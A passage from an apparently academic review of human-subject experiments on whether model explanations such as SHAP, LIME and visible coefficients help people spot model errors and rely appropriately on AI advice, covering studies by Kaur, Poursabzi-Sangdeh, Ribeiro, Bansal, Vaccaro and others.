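For *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) observed 11 data scientists at a large technology company. Each examined a model that used 1994 US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Five worked with SHAP displays of a boosted tree model, and six worked with a readable additive model and plots of its curves.

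The researchers had planted faults in the data. For example, they had changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, so predictions jumped at that age. Only four participants noticed anything odd about the jump, even though the researchers counted any sign of confusion or suspicion. One participant said of it, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Only one participant noticed that federal employees appeared under three different job labels. On average, participants found 2.5 of six problems, yet they rated their confidence that they understood the displays at 5.6 out of 7.

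Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience, using the same data and models. When asked what the score on a local display meant, 5.6% answered accurately and 55% did not understand the score at all. Participants who saw the additive model answered questions about the displays more accurately and with less mental effort than those who saw SHAP.

For about half of the participants, the researchers rearranged the variable names so that the least influential variables appeared most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they rated it just as ready for deployment as the others did. Across all groups, about two thirds gave a favourable deployment rating to a model trained on faulty data. The results of both studies show that many practitioners misread these displays, but neither study included a group without explanations,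 so they do not show that the displays made judgement worse.

Lay readers also struggle with relevance scores. In *CoAX* (2026), an experiment with importance and attribution displays, 335 people took part after a tutorial, and another 165 were excluded because they failed a simple comprehension check. Excluding them is reasonable in a study of how people reason with scores, but a bank can't exclude customers who misunderstand its explanations.

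### Whether understanding reveals errors

People can understand a short enough explanation of a simple model. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues asked 1,250 online workers to estimate the prices of apartments in New York. Four groups had the help of a linear regression, which used either two or eight variables and had its coefficients either visible or hidden. A fifth group had no model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and everyone with a model saw the same predictions for almost all apartments. Visible coefficients are a perfectly faithful explanation of a linear model, so unfaithful scores can't explain the results.

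Participants guessed each prediction before seeing it. Those who could see the coefficients of the two-variable model guessed best, so they understood it better. But on ordinary apartments they followed it no more closely than other people followed the hidden eight-variable model. Following it more closely would have helped, since their own estimates were less accurate on average than the model's. They did report slightly more confidence in its predictions, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale.

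The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its prediction was far too high. Participants who saw the coefficients could have worked out why, but they stayed closer to the wrong prediction than those who didn't see them. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices closer to the national average, gave the same result.

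Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the coefficients were distracting people from the odd combination of rooms. In a third experiment, participants gave their own estimates before they learned that there was a model. The researchers measured how far each person then moved toward it,

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{|u_2 - u_1|}{|m - u_1|},$$

where $u_1$ is the first estimate, $u_2$ the final one and $m$ the model's prediction. A value of 0 means that the person ignored the model, and 1 that they adopted its prediction. This measure hardly differed between the visible two-variable model and the hidden eight-variable one. But people who saw coefficients corrected the model's mistakes better than in the first two experiments, perhaps because they had already looked at the apartments by themselves. In a fourth experiment, some participants also saw a note pointing out the unusual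 apartments. Among them, the disadvantage of seeing the coefficients almost disappeared. This is good evidence for the distraction theory, but the note was doing what the explanation was supposed to do.

The experiments in the LIME paper had much more favourable results. In one, online workers compared the newsgroup classifier that relied on message headers with a second version, which Ribeiro and colleagues had trained after removing many words that would not be useful elsewhere. The second version was less accurate on held-out messages (88.6% against 94.0%) but more accurate on web pages about religion (69.0% against 57.3%). Workers saw six messages, with up to six words highlighted for each classifier, and judged which classifier would do better in the real world. The experiment used 100 workers for each combination of explanation method and message selection method.

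Workers did well with every combination. They did better with LIME than with a simpler method that deletes influential words until the prediction changes. They also did better when an algorithm selected messages whose explanations covered many important words without repetition. But no group saw the messages and predictions without explanations, so the experiment can't show how much the explanations contributed. As a partial substitute for that comparison, Ribeiro and colleagues cite a study by Groce and colleagues in which people overlooked the fault in these data even after examining many of a classifier's mistakes.

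A follow-up tested whether workers could repair the worse classifier. Ten people marked words it shouldn't use, and the researchers retrained it separately for each person. Five new people then corrected each of the ten retrained classifiers, and another five corrected each of the resulting 50. For each final classifier, the three rounds took under 11 minutes of work in total, and accuracy on the religion pages rose. The workers had never seen those pages, so they must have recognised words that would not be useful outside the newsgroups.

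The best-known experiment in the paper used a deliberately bad image classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues trained it on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, and it learned to call an animal a wolf if the background was snowy. They showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. The students then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations.

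| Response, out of 27 students | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 | 3 |
| Named snow as something it might use | 12 | 25 |

The increase in students who mentioned snow is large, although some of it may come from looking at the photographs twice. The fall in trust is harder to interpret because distrust was the correct answer for everyone. The experiment would have needed to include a good classifier as well to show that the explanations improved the students' judgement and didn't just make them more suspicious.

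An explanation that names the variables a model uses can expose its use of an irrelevant variable, but is much less likely to expose its misuse of a relevant one. Readers of the LIME explanations already knew that message headers are irrelevant to religious belief and that snow is irrelevant to whether an animal is a dog or a wolf. In the apartment model, the number of bathrooms is a relevant variable, and the only error was in how the model combined it with the number of bedrooms.

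### Whether people follow the right advice

Earlier studies had reported that explanations improve people's decisions, but Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the AI in those studies was usually much more accurate than the people. In one study, people identified 51% of deceptive hotel reviews correctly on their own and about 75% with explanations, but the AI alone identified 87%, so people would have done better by following it every time.

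Bansal and colleagues recruited 1,626 people and made the AI about as accurate as the participants. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered questions from a law school admission test. Some saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation. The explanation was usually text that LIME had identified as influential for the reviews, and a short written argument for the test questions. Each condition had about 100 participants, who earned extra for correct answers. On the reviews, they could also earn a further bonus, but not by always following the AI.

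On the beer reviews, the AI alone was right 84% of the time and people alone 82%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89%, so they combined their own judgement with the AI's. People who also saw an explanation of the AI's answer reached 88%, which was not significantly different. Explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy on the other two tasks either.

For the beer reviews and test questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong. With an AI that is right 84% of the time, these effects cancel out if the share of wrong advice that people follow rises by about five times as many percentage points as the share of right advice they follow. Overall accuracy can therefore stay the same despite a large increase in overreliance (following wrong predictions). For the book reviews, explanations instead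 raised accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the AI's mistakes there were so obvious that participants learned to discount its advice.

They also tried explaining the alternative answer whenever the AI was less confident. People then agreed with doubtful advice less often, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. On the beer reviews, 70% of participants found the AI's help useful when a person had written these explanations, compared with 57% of those who saw only the AI's confidence. As with the apartments, people's opinions of the help did not reliably indicate whether it improved their decisions.

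### What later studies found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI help did better than people alone (Hedges' $g = 0.64$, measured in standard deviations), but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone ($g = -0.23$). Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference.

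Whether people or the AI were better at the task mattered much more. When people were better, the combination beat both people alone and the AI alone ($g = 0.46$). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone ($g = -0.54$). In one pair of experiments, the AI was right 73% of the time on both tasks. People judging whether hotel reviews were fake were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI's help. On photographs of birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to follow the AI.

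Their result for explanations is weaker evidence than Bansal and colleagues' experiments, because it pools many kinds of explanation and compares studies that differ in other ways. They also had too few studies to tell whether explanations help with only some kinds of AI. Their suggestion that researchers pay less attention to explanations therefore goes further than the data require, but the data do count against a large benefit in most settings.

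More recent analyses had similar results. *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (Haag, 2025) found that AI support with explanations improved people's performance on classification tasks, but that the explanations were not the main reason. The type of explanation made little difference. Haag (2026) covers 4,589 participants and again compares explained AI support with unaided decisions, a comparison that can't separate the benefit of the explanation from the benefit of the prediction. Studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger gains.

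One experiment suggests that the type of explanation can affect how well people perform. According to *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026), Valerie Chen and colleagues compared a control group with people who saw highlighted variables and people who saw similar past cases. Those who saw highlighted variables did worse than the control group on census data and somewhat better on a text task. Only similar cases improved overall performance. Faithfulness also affects behaviour. *Imperfections of XAI* (2025), a study of 136 people, found that imperfect explanations changed both how people relied on an AI and how well they performed with it.

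These findings may not carry over to loan officers or doctors. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, criticises the field for depending on lay online workers and for often using simulated advice instead of advice from a real AI system.

### Why the benefits are small

One explanation is that in many tasks people can't check the model's reasons. Suppose the lender refuses applicant B and tells the loan officer that only B's income of 0.3 counted. An officer who has B's payslip showing a true income of 0.6 can correct the decision. Without such outside knowledge, the officer learns which input the model used but not whether B would repay. Someone who reads a whole beer review, by contrast, can judge it directly, so highlighted words add little. Explanations should help most when people can't easily judge the answer but can judge the reason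 for it.

Reading explanations also takes effort. Bansal and colleagues analysed participants' written accounts of how they had used the AI. Only 17 described using explanations to check its reasoning, while 29 used them to skim the text faster. In the apartment experiments, people who saw all eight coefficients were worst at predicting the model's output and made the largest errors on ordinary apartments. Those participants received a flat fee, so they had little reason to study the coefficients. But Bansal and colleagues paid bonuses for accuracy and explanations still weren't useful, so a lack of incentive can't be the only reason.

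Finally, an explanation may persuade people whether or not the prediction is right. In the experiments with beer reviews and test questions, people followed more wrong advice when it came with reasons. But in the apartment experiments, seeing the model's coefficients didn't make people follow it more closely on ordinary apartments, which suggests the effect isn't general.

Effort and persuasion help explain the failures, but people's ability to check a model's reasons also explains why they did so well with the snow and the message headers. It is therefore the most useful of the three ideas for predicting where relevance scores will help.

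### Local, global and regional displays

Kaur and colleagues asked about local and global displays separately. For local displays, 22% of participants described the scores accurately or partly accurately, compared with about 4% for global displays. But slightly more participants failed to understand the local displays at all (55%, compared with 48% for global displays). This is weak evidence that local scores are easier to explain, and no evidence that they lead to better decisions.

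The experiments on decisions don't settle the matter either. Bansal and colleagues used only local explanations, while the coefficients in the apartment experiments described the model globally, and the two sets used different tasks. *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) gave PD curves, permutation importance and Kernel SHAP to ten novices and ten experts, but was designed to measure usability and satisfaction, not reliance.

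None of these experiments tested regional explanations. A useful test would plant an error that affects only one group, such as faulty savings data that harms the scores of self-employed applicants. Participants would see a local, global or regional display, and the researchers would measure how often they followed right and wrong predictions inside and outside that group. A regional display might help people see that the error affects every self-employed applicant and no employed ones. It might also lead them to distrust correct predictions for the self-employed, so the test would need to measure reliance on right and wrong predictions separately.

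### Advising lay users and debugging by experts

Defenders of relevance scores can reply that many of these experiments tested the wrong use. Unlike a lay user with a few seconds to decide whether one prediction is wrong, a developer can compare many predictions, form a suspicion and test it on the data. One discovery may improve every later prediction, while a false alarm only takes time to check. Scores can therefore be useful for debugging even if they rarely show which individual predictions to override.

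The experiments support part of this reply. Studying explanations of several messages helped people choose and repair a classifier, and 25 of the 27 students recognised the role of snow. But expertise alone doesn't explain the results. The people who repaired the newsgroup classifier were online workers with no training in machine learning, while the data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' study missed most of the planted faults. In the survey, more experienced people read the displays more accurately and were more cautious about deployment, but even some very experienced participants accepted the scrambled explanations.

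How people used the displays seems to matter more. The survey participants who treated something odd as a reason to investigate tended to argue against deployment, while others made up an explanation for it. Someone who sees predicted income jump at age 38 can find the fault by counting how many high earners in the data are exactly 38.
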